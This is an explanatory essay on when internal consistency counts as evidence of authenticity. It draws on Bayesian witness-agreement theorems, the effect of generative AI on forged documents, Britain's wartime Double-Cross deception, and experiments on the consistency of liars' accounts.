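# When internal consistency stops being evidence of authenticity

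## Why agreement counts as evidence, and when it does not

Internal consistency is the absence of contradiction within a statement, a document or a set of documents. People use it to judge whether something is genuine. A detective compares two alibis, an archivist checks the dates in a diary against one another, and an editor looks for a page in a leaked dossier that does not fit the rest. The test has worked fairly well because honest people agree without effort when they describe the same events, while a liar or forger has to construct the agreement and often makes mistakes. Generative AI, meaning programs that write text or make pictures on request, has made that agreement easy to construct. How useful the test remains depends partly on these programs, but more on a problem that philosophers were already discussing in the 1940s, with unreliable witnesses as their standard example.

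Consistency, coherence, authenticity and truth are different properties, as a ship's logbook and three letters that the captain supposedly sent home from the same voyage can illustrate. The papers are consistent if no entry contradicts another. They are coherent if they also support one another, so that each is more probable if the others are true. For example, the log might record a storm on 6 May, while one letter mentions a lost sail and another includes a request for money to replace it. The papers are authentic if the captain wrote them on that voyage, and they are true if the storm happened. A captain who sold the sail in port and invented the storm would leave papers that are consistent, coherent and authentic, but false. A forger working from harbour records a century later could produce papers that are accurate in every line but inauthentic. Comparing the papers shows only how well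 they fit together. Inferring that they are authentic or true also requires a premise about how papers like these come to agree.

### Lewis's witnesses

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Any one report may do little to confirm the story, and the story may be improbable to begin with, but he argued that the witnesses' agreement makes it highly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his reason: "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". There are so many possible false stories that two false witnesses who choose separately will hardly ever choose the same one. Lewis compared such agreement to drawing the single white marble from a very large lot several times running. He assumed that liars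 would choose different stories, and psychologists have since tested that assumption in experiments.

The argument compares two probabilities, that of the agreement if the story is true and that of the agreement if it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. For a document, the ratio is the probability of an observation if the document is genuine, divided by its probability if someone fabricated it. Bayes's theorem turns the ratio into a change of opinion:

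odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however striking the observation may look.

Agreement can be strong evidence even when each witness is usually wrong. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose, for illustration, that each witness, having had a very poor view, names the real culprit one time in five and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. A witness then names Smith with probability 0.2 if he is guilty and about 0.089 if he is innocent, a ratio of 2.25. One such report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 20%. Five raise it to 86.5%, and ten to 99.7%.

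The multiplication is legitimate only if the witnesses reached their stories separately, as Lewis insisted. A novel can be more coherent than life, and Olsson reports in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) that Lewis thought it absurd that dishonest witnesses might serve the truth by meeting beforehand to square their accounts. Similarly, Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that adding a witness who merely repeats another does not change the probability of what they assert.

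The usual way to make "separately" exact is conditional independence. Let A be the proposition that Smith did it, ¬A its denial, and E₁ and E₂ the facts that the first and second witness name him. The witnesses are conditionally independent if

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A) = P(E₂ | ¬A)

If we already know whether Smith did it, the first witness's statement doesn't help us predict the second's. One report can still make another more likely, but only through the facts. In Olsson's example, Peter testifies that Robert is a professional criminal, and Helen may testify that Robert has a gun. Peter's testimony makes Helen's more likely because it makes it more likely that Robert is a criminal, and therefore that he has a gun for Helen to have noticed. Collusion violates the second equation, because if Smith is innocent and the first witness has named him, a colluding partner is almost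 certain to name him too.

### Reports that are worthless one by one

Lewis set a second condition, that each report have at least some credibility by itself. Laurence BonJour rejected this condition in 1985, writing that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He argued that if the witnesses are truly independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if all of them are known to be habitual liars. This mattered greatly to BonJour because he was then defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how they fit together rather than by a privileged foundation. If agreement could give credibility to reports that had none, perhaps coherence could likewise justify beliefs that had no justification on their own.

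Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, showed that under conditional independence this cannot happen. The proof is short. A report is worthless when hearing it changes nothing:

P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A)

By Bayes's theorem that is the same as supposing that each witness is exactly as likely to name Smith if he is innocent as if he is guilty, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. Conditional independence permits multiplying the ratios, and 1 × 1 = 1. Hence

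P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A)

and a third or a thirtieth witness of the same sort alters nothing. Huemer's proof covered witnesses who assert the same thing. Olsson's extends to witnesses who report different but related facts, like Robert's gun and Robert's profession.

Applied to the ten suspects, the theorem leaves Smith's probability of guilt at 10% even after twenty independent witnesses have all named him. Most people find this counterintuitive, and Roche relays a good explanation from Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji. People picture a witness about whom they know nothing, and so treat "truth-teller" and "liar" as equally likely. With ten suspects, that witness is already informative. A truth-teller can name only the culprit, while a liar can name any of the nine others, so a liar names an innocent Smith only one time in nine. One report from such a witness raises Smith's probability of guilt from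 10% to 50%, and a report from a second witness like this raises it to 90%. For the reports to be worthless, each witness must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. All twenty witnesses are then exactly as likely to name Smith if he is innocent as if he is guilty.

Roche also offers a reading on which BonJour and Lewis are compatible. By "no credibility", BonJour may have meant that a report is at least as likely to be false as true, and the witnesses with the poor view show that agreement among such reports can be strong evidence. Agreement supports Smith's guilt if the witnesses do better than a blind guess, but if they do worse, each further accusation makes it less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Roche's reading as non-standard, though it reports that BonJour later moved away from coherentism.

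Huemer, too, changed his mind about what he had proved. Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, argued that conditional independence asks for more than a coherentist needs. The purpose of requiring independence was to exclude the witness who finds out what the other will say and repeats it. A weaker condition excludes that witness as well:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A)

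Once the first witness has named Smith, the second is more likely to name him too if he is guilty than if he is innocent. The two reports together can therefore be evidence of his guilt even if each is worthless alone. But Huemer himself points out that, awkwardly, in every such case Smith's guilt also becomes more probable if neither witness names him. Suppose the starting odds are even. If Smith is guilty, both witnesses name him with probability 0.4, neither does with probability 0.4, and exactly one does with probability 0.2. If he is innocent, each witness independently names him with probability 0.5. One witness's report alone then tells an investigator nothing, but the probability of guilt rises to 62% if both witnesses name Smith or if neither does.

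Huemer removes the oddity by redefining a worthless report as one that changes nothing when the other witness fails to back it up, so that P(A | E₁, ¬E₂) = P(A). But this also gives up much of what BonJour wanted. If a report leaves the probability unchanged when unsupported and raises it when supported, it has already raised it somewhat before anyone hears the second witness, which amounts to Lewis's "some credibility". (Huemer still finds coherentism implausible, for other reasons.) His inequality is still useful outside philosophy, because its right-hand side is what a suspicious reader should try to estimate, the probability that the second report matches the first if both are false. Copying and collusion push that probability towards 1.

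Another exception to the theorem matters more in practice. Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the result does not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Suppose, in the ten-suspect example, that each witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, so that neither witness's naming Smith is evidence against him. Both now add that the culprit wore a green scarf, where a hundred colours were equally likely beforehand and a liar picks one at random. One witness's mention of green still does nothing for the case against Smith. But two mentions are a hundred times as probable if Smith is guilty and both witnesses saw him as they are if two liars picked the same colour, so the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 10% to 92%. The scarf's colour is a second hidden fact that links the honest reports, so they are no longer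 independent given guilt alone. Investigators have long valued such matches, but they count as evidence only on the assumption that two liars would not invent the same scarf. One person inventing both statements could easily make them match.

Some philosophers hoped to measure the coherence of a set of reports so that a higher score would mean a higher probability of truth. Two impossibility results rule out such a measure in general, even if the witnesses are independent, each has some credibility, and reliability is equal in the cases compared. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) constructed two sets of three statements, one more likely to be true when the witnesses' reliability is low and the other when it is high. Whichever set scores as more coherent, it is the less probable one at some level of reliability. Olsson (2005) considered two witnesses asserting the same proposition. For any measure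 whose score in that situation varies with the probabilities involved, he showed how to choose the chance that the witnesses are reliable so that the higher score goes with the lower probability of truth. In an example from Olsson's earlier paper, two witnesses say that a dog died of witchcraft, while two others blame cancer and pneumonia respectively. Although the first pair agree perfectly, the second pair are more likely to be right.

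Huemer (2006), in a review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, objected to the theorems' assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports assert. If one witness repeats an improbable story several times, the repetition doesn't make it more coherent, but if several witnesses each tell it, their agreement is impressive, even though the contents are identical. Huemer concluded that coherence must depend partly on the sources. This is a problem for a reader who has only a file, because the contents alone do not reveal how many people are behind them. Coherence still has a weaker connection to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Staffan Angere in which, on almost every established measure, the more coherent set was the more probable one in most cases. Incoherence is also still often a good reason to look again.

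### When fakes pass as often as genuine files

The easiest thing to check in a file from an unknown source is whether it contradicts itself. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of genuine files of some type are free of contradictions, while the rest contain ordinary record-keeping errors, and that a careless forger produces a consistent file in 5% of attempts. The likelihood ratio for a consistent file is then 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. An examiner who thought the file was as likely genuine as not should now be about 95% confident that it is genuine, and one who started at 10% should end at 67%. A contradiction would also be informative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 9.5 to 1 against authenticity.

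If the forger is replaced by a generator whose files are consistent 95% of the time, the ratio for a consistent file falls to 0.90 / 0.95, about 0.95, and the examiner who began at even odds is left with a 49% probability that the file is genuine. A contradiction now favours authenticity by two to one, because 10% of genuine files contain one and only 5% of generated files do. This stops being true once the fabricator learns of it and has the program plant enough wrong dates to raise the share of flawed files to 10%. Both ratios are then exactly 1, and checking a file for contradictions no longer helps the examiner judge whether it is genuine.

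How often genuine files are consistent matters as well. If only 60% of genuine files of the type were consistent, compared with 95% of the generator's files, the likelihood ratio would be 0.63, and consistency would be a reason for suspicion.

The ratio can fall from 18 towards 1 without a perfect generator, or even a program that writes. If half of all forgers are careless and half use the generator, fakes pass 50% of the time and the ratio drops to 1.8. A careless forger who can produce drafts easily and check them for contradictions can lower the ratio nearly as far as the generator does, without becoming any more skilful. If he produces twenty separate drafts and submits one only if it contains no contradiction, the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the ratio for the file that reaches the examiner is about 1.4.

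Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, a paper from July of that year on AI-generated results in science, build a general argument on the same fraction. They write T for "the artifact achieves what it claims to" and C for "it looks convincing", and observe that people see C and want to know T. The weight of a convincing appearance is then

Λ = P(C | T) / P(C | ¬T)

Genuine work nearly always looks convincing, so the numerator is close to 1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends almost entirely on the denominator, which is how often inauthentic artifacts look convincing. In the paper's words, "Evidence lives in the denominator". Once fakes look convincing as often as genuine work does, collecting more convincing examples cannot help. The only way to tell whether that has happened is to find out how often fakes pass.

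Kamitani and Shirakawa also show why Lewis's marble comparison fails for a generator. Training concentrates a generator on plausible outputs, so it does not choose evenly from everything that somebody could write. An observer who marvels at a convincing output as one hit among an enormous number N of possible outputs, as Lewis marvelled at two liars choosing the same story from a very large number, therefore overestimates the likelihood ratio. The overestimate is a factor of N/k, where k is the effective number of options, which they define as one divided by the chance of a convincing output when the target is absent. In their running example, N is a million and k is fifty, so the observer overestimates the ratio by a factor of twenty thousand. Longer and more detailed outputs increase N, and so amaze the observer more, but they do not change k.

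The paper uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to explain why improving the artifact can't supply the missing evidence. Information about the target enters once, through the primary record, meaning the measurement or note that was in contact with the events. Someone produces an exhibit, such as a report or a picture, from the record, and a reader forms a judgement from the exhibit. In a one-way chain like this, no step can contain more information about the target than the step before it. If a clerk removes the differences between three witness statements before filing them, the file becomes more consistent, but it holds at most as much information about the event as the three statements did. It probably holds less, since the differences may have reflected what each witness was in a position to see. The theorem no longer applies if information arrives from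 outside the chain, as when an editor phones the harbour office to check a date and corrects it.

Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference, and that their slogan is an approximation that fails where genuine work often looks unconvincing. Their argument is useful because it directs attention to the choice of test. In their example, a picture that a person was looking at is reconstructed from that person's brain activity. If the test is whether the reconstruction looks realistic, they suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions pass, but so do 90% of spurious ones, because the image generator makes everything look realistic. A genuine reconstruction is then only 1.06 times as likely to pass as a spurious one. If the test is whether the reconstruction can pick out the true picture from a hundred candidates, perhaps 90% of genuine ones pass and 1%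 of spurious ones, so the ratio for the same reconstruction is 90. Consistency in a document is like realism in a picture, because a competent generator produces it whether or not the result is genuine.

### One author behind many reports

The witnesses in Lewis's argument are separate people, and he stipulated as much. A reader of ten statements has to allow for the possibility that one person or program wrote them all, and even a small allowance has large effects. Suppose that each witness names the suspect with probability 0.7 if the suspect is guilty and 0.3 if not, that the prior probability of guilt is 50%, and that if there is a single author, every report names the suspect regardless of guilt. With n reports, all accusing, and a probability c of a single author, the probability of guilt is

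[(1 − c) × 0.7ⁿ + c] / [(1 − c) × (0.7ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ) + 2c]

The table gives the result for three values of c. The numbers are illustrative.

| Agreeing reports | No chance of one author | 1% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 63.3% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 90.5% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 93.4% | 62.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 79.1% | 52.7% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 51.9% | 50.1% |

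If there is initially a 1% chance that a single author wrote all the reports, the probability of guilt peaks near 93% at five reports and falls to about 79% at ten. Ten honest but fallible witnesses seldom agree completely. Even when the suspect is guilty, they do so less than 3% of the time, whereas reports from a single author always agree. The probability of a single author therefore rises from 1% to about 42% by the tenth accusation and 96% by the twentieth. At that point the reports provide almost no evidence of guilt, and the probability of guilt is falling back toward its starting value. If the initial chance of a single author is 20%, the probability of guilt never passes 69% and peaks at two reports.

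This model adapts one in *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016), which begins with laboratory tests on a Roman pot. The tests distinguish British from Italian clay with a 30% error rate, but 1% of pots were contaminated during manufacture and test positive 90% of the time whatever the clay. There too, confidence peaks at five unanimous results. The paper also varies the assumptions. If 80% of the contaminated pots are British, the probability of British origin settles at 80% instead of 50%, so a long run of agreement eventually shows only how common British pots are among contaminated ones. For a dossier with one author, the corresponding figure is how often such authors accuse the guilty, which may be well under half for people who make a practice of framing others. If the tests retain a little accuracy on contaminated pots, confidence first falls and then climbs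 again as results accumulate.

Gunn and colleagues then turned to police identity parades, using experimental error rates. Witnesses failed to identify a perpetrator who was present 48% of the time, and the team estimated that they would pick an innocent suspect from a line of six about 13% of the time. The hidden failure is a biased parade, for instance one in which only the suspect fits the description, and the team assumed that 90% of witnesses would then choose the suspect, guilty or not. If one parade in a hundred is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt declines after the third unanimous identification and never reaches 95%. If one in ten thousand is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three. The size of the effect depends on the simplifying assumption that a parade is either fully biased or not biased at all, and that bias affects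 every witness alike.

Dependence can also be partial. In the simple model that Kamitani and Shirakawa use, n results with a correlation of ρ between every pair carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred results are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a thousand to about ten.

An old rule of Jewish law seems to express the same distrust of unanimity. The Sanhedrin tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues modelled these votes using modern estimates of how often juries err. They found that the probability of guilt falls as the panel nears unanimity, so excluding unanimous verdicts substantially reduces false convictions. This statistical rationale is theirs, whereas the Talmud's stated reason is that the court must put off sentence until the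 next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Judges also confer, as the team acknowledges, so their votes were not independent.

The rule suggests that a dissenting report can make guilt more likely. In the earlier example, there were ten reports and a 1% chance that they all came from a single author who always accuses. If one of the ten exonerates the suspect, that author can't have written them all, and the probability of guilt is 99.9%, compared with 79% for ten accusations. But an author who understands this can fake the dissent too. If the 1% chance is of an author who always supplies nine accusations and one denial, the probability of guilt given the same ten reports is about 93%.

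## Germany's spies in wartime Britain, all run by one office

Between the fall of France in June 1940 and the Allied return there in 1944, German intelligence received reports from agents all over Britain. The reports broadly agreed because MI5, the British security service, controlled the agents. Some were captured spies who had changed sides to save their lives, others had joined the Germans in order to deceive them, and others were invented. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) claims that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". Masterman, an Oxford historian who had chaired the committee supervising the agents, wrote the book as a secret report in the summer of 1945. His claim covers only agents. The Germans also had aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages, prisoners of war, neutral embassies, and whatever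 they had learned before 1940 and could update from newspapers.

A section of MI5 known as B.1.a ran the agents from day to day. The Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross, supervised the work. Its members came from MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6, the armed services and the home-defence authorities, and it met 226 times between January 1941 and May 1945. They decided what the Germans could safely be told and compared the agents' reports. If two agents contradicted each other on an important fact that was easy to check, the Germans might distrust both. But the reports also "must not bear too close a resemblance to one another", as Masterman put it. MI5 kept agents from knowing one another where it could, so that the exposure of one would not expose the rest. The Germans also preferred this for security, and it made their sources look independent.

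### Juan Pujol and his invented colleagues

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British code-named Garbo, began deceiving the Germans on his own. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, British officials in Madrid and Lisbon rebuffed him three times in 1941. German intelligence in Madrid took him on, believing that he was a pro-Nazi official about to travel to London. He went to Lisbon instead, and for nine months wrote letters pretending to be in England, using a guidebook, a map and an outdated railway timetable. He also invented three sub-agents, in the west of England, Glasgow and Liverpool.

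Pujol had never seen Britain, and his mistakes showed it. He could not convert pence into shillings, so his sub-agents' expenses made no sense, and he wrote that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine". The Germans trusted him anyway, and made elaborate preparations to intercept a convoy to Malta that he had made up. In April 1942 the British brought him to London, where MI5 paired him with Tomás Harris, a Spanish-speaking case officer.

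By 1944 the two men had invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow, an indiscreet American sergeant and a Welsh nationalist who led a group of fascists in Swansea. By MI5's count they wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words, hiding the reports in secret ink within innocent correspondence. They also had a radio from 1943, and exchanged more than 500 messages with Madrid between January 1944 and the Normandy landings in June.

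### Keeping the stories straight

A spy working alone is unlikely to forget what he has already reported, but Masterman thought an office was extremely likely to. B.1.a therefore filed and indexed every message to and from its agents, and kept notes of the journeys and conversations that made up each agent's supposed life. Garbo's file ran to more than fifty volumes. Masterman later thought the files too elaborate, because the essentials got lost in them. Each agent also had a case officer who knew his history well enough to say, for example, that a man who had reported being down to his last £20 three weeks earlier should be demanding money by now.

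Where possible, the agents did the spying they claimed to have done. If the Germans asked about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went there and noted what a nervous spy could have seen. Masterman explains why with the example of a man who claims to have escaped along a route he has never travelled. An interrogator asks about the ferry across a little river, and the man describes one, although anyone who had been there would know that travellers crossed by a bridge.

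Most of what the agents reported was true, since the Germans would believe a lie only if they had found earlier reports reliable. The ministry or service concerned had to approve every item, and might strike out three quarters of a report on an airfield. Some true information was safe to send because it would arrive too late to be useful. In a letter postmarked well before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of Garbo's sub-agents reported a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 had timed the letter to reach the Germans when they could no longer use it. The Germans replied, "we are sorry they arrived too late but your last reports were magnificent".

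When the facts threatened to contradict a story, the office invented an explanation. Garbo's man in Liverpool would have seen too much of the preparations for the same landings, so the office had him fall ill and stop reporting. Garbo then told the Germans that the man had died, and MI5 placed a death notice in the *Liverpool Daily Post*. The Germans sent the widow their sympathy. A newspaper is ordinarily an external record, meaning evidence that the fabricator did not write, but here the fabricator had written the notice. In January 1943, when an agent was supposed to have sabotaged the de Havilland aircraft works, MI5 also had camouflage experts arrange the site so that aerial photographs would show explosion damage.

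Even an agent's touch on the Morse key had to match his earlier transmissions. A British operator who had been imitating an agent called Rover died in the winter of 1944–45, and a second operator had to imitate the first. The new operator told the Germans that a lorry had knocked Rover down in the blackout, breaking his ribs and dislocating his collarbone. The injuries explained Rover's two months of silence and any change in his keying.

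The British could also see which stories had worked. Decrypted German messages, which Masterman calls "secret sources", showed whether a report had gone on to Berlin and what officers there thought of it. The questions the Germans asked next, and the money they paid, also showed how far they trusted each agent. MI5 could therefore repair or drop a story according to how the Germans had reacted to the last report, an advantage forgers rarely have.

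### What the agreement cost

Going by Masterman's description, B.1.a had about a dozen officers, besides secretaries, radio operators and guards. A single captured parachutist might need a case officer, a radio operator, at least two guards, a housekeeper and perhaps an officer with a car. Masterman thought a case officer should ideally handle one major case at a time, and never more than two. Pujol spent six to eight hours a day in 1943 drafting, enciphering and planning. It took months, and often years, for an agent to earn enough trust to be worth using. At the beginning of 1944 this work sustained some twenty channels to the Germans, who unwittingly paid about £85,000 towards the costs over the course of the war. Doing the work by hand limited how many people an office could invent, but that limit matters much less when a program plays the parts.

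The British also gave the Germans real information to establish their agents. Masterman calls this information "danegeld", after the tribute that English kings once paid to Viking raiders. In early 1942 the army's Home Forces command warned that controlling the enemy's spies was useless if it meant giving away too much, and suggested that abandoning the agents might be better. Masterman thought the danegeld had usually been modest, because many agents established themselves without giving away anything especially secret.

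The deception also required realistic radio traffic from imaginary divisions, and in June 1943 the planners reported that they did not have the manpower to produce it. Work on inventing a false army did not properly get going until the following winter. In *D-Day's Bodyguard*, Pattison describes signallers transmitting coded messages whose meaning they did not know, in eight-hour shifts around the clock, seven days a week.

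All these people had to keep the secret or not know it, and it nearly got out several times. Pujol's wife almost exposed him because she could not stand living in England, according to declassified MI5 files described in the *Irish Times* article *D-Day landings put at risk by double agent's homesick wife*. In May 1944 the Germans lured home an intelligence officer in Lisbon who had been secretly helping the British and knew that one of Germany's best agents was under British control. MI5 had to close that agent's case a month before the invasion. Masterman doubted that the system could have survived if the invasion had been postponed to the end of the year.

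### The deception over Normandy

By the spring of 1944 the Allies could no longer hide that they would land somewhere between the Cherbourg peninsula and Dunkirk. They wanted the Germans to expect the attack later and further east than it would come, in the Pas de Calais. After the Normandy landings, they wanted the Germans to keep waiting for a second, larger invasion. The agents' main task was to report details from which German staff officers would draw these conclusions themselves. Most of the details concerned the First US Army Group, a largely imaginary force under General Patton that was supposedly waiting in Kent and Essex.

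Garbo and a Polish officer code-named Brutus reported the locations of units in an army in Kent. An agent called Tate, supposedly a farm worker, passed on the railway timetable for moving the force to its ports, which he claimed to have got from a clerk in Ashford. Treasure, who supposedly spent her weekends in Bristol, reported seeing hardly any troops in the south-west. Mullet, supposedly employed by an insurance company, reported that the government had asked the company for information about factories around Calais. The reports were coherent as well as consistent, since an army in Kent bound for Calais would explain the trains, the quiet roads around Bristol and the interest in French factories. But they all came from one office, so their agreement was no evidence that the army existed, as with the single author's reports in the earlier probability model.

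On 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo claimed to have conferred with all his agents. He reported that none of Patton's army group had taken part in the attack, and that Normandy must therefore be a diversion. Immediately afterwards the Germans moved two armoured divisions towards the Pas de Calais and cancelled an infantry division's orders to leave the area. A German map of British forces dated 15 May, which the Allies later captured in Italy, shows that the Germans had already accepted the invented formations as real. In July they told Garbo that he had won the Iron Cross.

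Accounts differ on how much this affected the battle. MI5 credits the deception with keeping two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August. Masterman estimated that it held back about seven divisions suitable for an attack, for a fortnight. He also relays newspaper reports that General Jodl, of the German high command, put the number at fifteen, but according to those reports the divisions were also kept there to protect missile sites. A HistoryNet column casts doubt on the usual story about Garbo, citing Mary Kathryn Barbier's book *D-Day Deception*. Barbier argues that other factors contributed at least as much to the Allied victory, and that the landings could have succeeded without the deception.

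### Why the Germans believed their agents

The agents' agreement was only one reason the Germans believed an attack on Calais was coming. According to English Heritage's *D-Day Deception*, the plan was meant to reinforce what senior German commanders already thought. On the day of Garbo's message, Field Marshal Rommel told the German Seventh Army that the high command expected a big landing further up the coast within days. Before the landings in North Africa, the British had chosen nine agents to plant hints of attacks on Norway and northern France, but the Germans mostly expected one at Dakar in West Africa, an idea that seems to have come from their own side. Masterman concluded that they had largely deceived themselves. These two cases suggest that the agents' agreement was much more persuasive when it supported an existing belief.

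German intelligence officers also had reasons to believe their agents. The Abwehr, the military intelligence service, allowed any of its officers to recruit and run an agent, and an officer's prestige and presumably his income depended on how well his agents were regarded. When Berlin grew suspicious of an agent, the officer who ran him would do almost anything to defend him. An officer might also pass on a report without naming its source, and then nobody higher up could notice if the agent contradicted himself.

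MI5 once had an agent make crude and obvious blunders so that the Germans would realise he was under British control, form a false idea of how the British ran such agents, and so trust the others more. But the Germans went on trusting him too. If blunders like these did not discredit an agent, consistency can hardly have been the main reason for trusting him, and some of the work that went into B.1.a's files was probably unnecessary. Masterman himself admits to years of excessive caution. Still, the Germans did at times gravely suspect the agents Mutt and Jeff, who repeatedly warned of invasions of Norway that never came. They could check for themselves that these predictions had failed.

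They could check little else. The British had been excessively cautious because they feared that Germany had other spies in Britain whose reports would expose the false ones. They had some reason to fear this, since one recruit had been told to order late breakfasts at a London hotel until a German contact approached him. As far as MI5 could establish, there were no such spies, and Garbo's reports helped to keep it that way. MI5 cites the official history's judgement that the Germans in Spain, flooded with his reports, made no further attempt to send agents to Britain.

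After the landings, the Germans could check the agents' reports independently by questioning prisoners. The prisoners came from real units that the agents had identified correctly, so the Germans concluded that the agents were also right about the units still in England, many of which did not exist.

The Germans did have one notable source that MI5 did not control, an informant in Spain and Portugal known as Ostro, who claimed to have agents in England but had invented them too. The Twenty Committee feared that he might name Normandy by a lucky guess, and considered several ways to get rid of him, but none worked. When flying bombs began to fall on London, the British wanted the Germans to think the bombs were overshooting, so that they would shorten the range. Ostro was sending false reports of where the bombs had landed, so the British plotted these locations on a map and adjusted their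 own agents' reports until the average of all the reported locations was where they wanted it.

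## Suspects who keep their stories straight

The Germans could question most of their agents only by letter or radio, and MI5 composed the replies. A detective can put two suspects in separate rooms and ask each anything. C. I. Lewis assumed that liars who could not copy one another would tell different stories, and since the 1990s psychologists have run experiments that show when this happens. Typically, some volunteers do something innocent, such as having lunch together, while others do something else, often a mock theft, and then claim they were at lunch. Interviewers question all of them, and the researchers score how consistent the true and false accounts are.

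The researchers distinguish four kinds of consistency. Suppose a suspect says that she spent the evening at the cinema with a friend. Her account has within-statement consistency if the details she gives in one interview fit together, and between-statement consistency if she gives the same account a week later. It has within-group consistency if the friend, questioned separately, tells the same story. It has statement-evidence consistency if it fits something the police know independently, such as the cinema's record of ticket sales. The first three kinds compare only the suspects' own statements.

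### What 52 studies found

The preprint *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* averages 257 results from 52 studies, with about 4,370 participants, separately for each kind of consistency. Each average is expressed as g, the difference between the mean consistency scores of truth-tellers and liars divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. A g of 0 means the two groups were equally consistent, and a positive g means truth-tellers were more consistent. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

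The table also converts g into two other measures, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. The first is the chance that a randomly chosen truth-teller is more consistent than a randomly chosen liar, where 50% would be a coin toss. The second is the likelihood ratio for a suspect whose score is closer to the average truth-teller's than to the average liar's.

| Kind of consistency | g | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent | Likelihood ratio |
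|---|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | 0.22 | 56% | 1.2 |
| Between one person's statements | 0.05 | 51% | 1.04 |
| Between members of a group | 0.39 | 61% | 1.4 |
| Between statement and evidence | 1.38 | 84% | 3.1 |

On these figures, an interviewer who starts at even odds that a suspect is truthful should end at about 51% after finding that the suspect has told much the same story twice. If the interviewer finds instead that the story fits the evidence, the probability should be about 75%.

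Some of the averages are much firmer than others. For each, the preprint gives a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the results are if liars and truth-tellers differ with how probable they are if they don't. For one person's successive statements, the results are almost ten times as probable if there is no difference, which is evidence that liars are as consistent as truth-tellers and not just a failure to find a gap. For groups, the estimate of 0.39 is moderate but not statistically significant, and the Bayes factor is only 1.43 in favour of no difference, so the question is open. The result for single statements is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the data are only 1.9 times as probable if there is a difference as if there isn't. The preprint calls that effect small and fragile, and attributes it mainly to rare contradictions. The evidence for the fourth effect is overwhelming.

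The difference in consistency between truth-tellers and liars depends heavily on how an experiment is set up. When Jeffrey Walczyk and colleagues used an automated procedure to ask people about their lives and recent activities, truth-tellers' odds of giving a consistent answer were ten times those of unprepared liars and eight times those of liars who had rehearsed. Experiments in which a trained interviewer questions a suspect in person have generally found much smaller differences in consistency within a statement, and sometimes none.

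### Repeating and reconstructing

In 1999 the Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis to explain why liars can be as consistent as truth-tellers, or more so. Liars know that a contradiction would look suspicious, so they prepare a story, memorise it and repeat it. Truth-tellers go back to their memory of the event each time, and because memory rebuilds the event at each recall, some details drop out, others come back, and a few change.

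Suspects' reports about their preparations fit this explanation. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, found that honest groups seldom plan for an interview, because they expect the truth to be obvious and their accounts to match without effort. Lying groups agree on answers to the questions they expect, and keep them short and vague so that there is less to contradict. An al-Qaeda training manual that police in Manchester found in 2000 recommended practising such answers and sticking to the cover story even when an interrogator showed members evidence of their involvement.

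In a small Dutch experiment from 1994, Willem Wagenaar and A. Dalderop sent six pairs of people to the zoo and asked six other pairs to invent a visit. The lying pairs agreed with each other more. The likelihood ratio for agreement was about 0.5, so a match between two accounts was evidence that the visit was invented. Granhag, Strömwall and a colleague found something similar in 2003 with pairs who had either eaten lunch together or made it up. The liars' accounts shared more themes, and the truth-tellers added more new information at a second interview. Across both groups, the researchers counted only three direct contradictions between the first and second interviews.

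Other results don't fit as well. In an earlier experiment, Granhag and Strömwall had people watch a staged violent incident and then questioned them three times over 11 days. The liars added more details over time than the truth-tellers did, possibly because the truth-tellers had had plenty of time to prepare their own version and were repeating it. Lying children and young teenagers have usually agreed with one another less than truthful ones, perhaps because they are worse at coordinating a story. These conflicting results make it less surprising that the average for groups is inconclusive.

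None of this refutes Lewis, because the lying pairs at the zoo and at lunch could confer. Their agreement was evidence that they had met beforehand, as real accomplices will if they get the chance.

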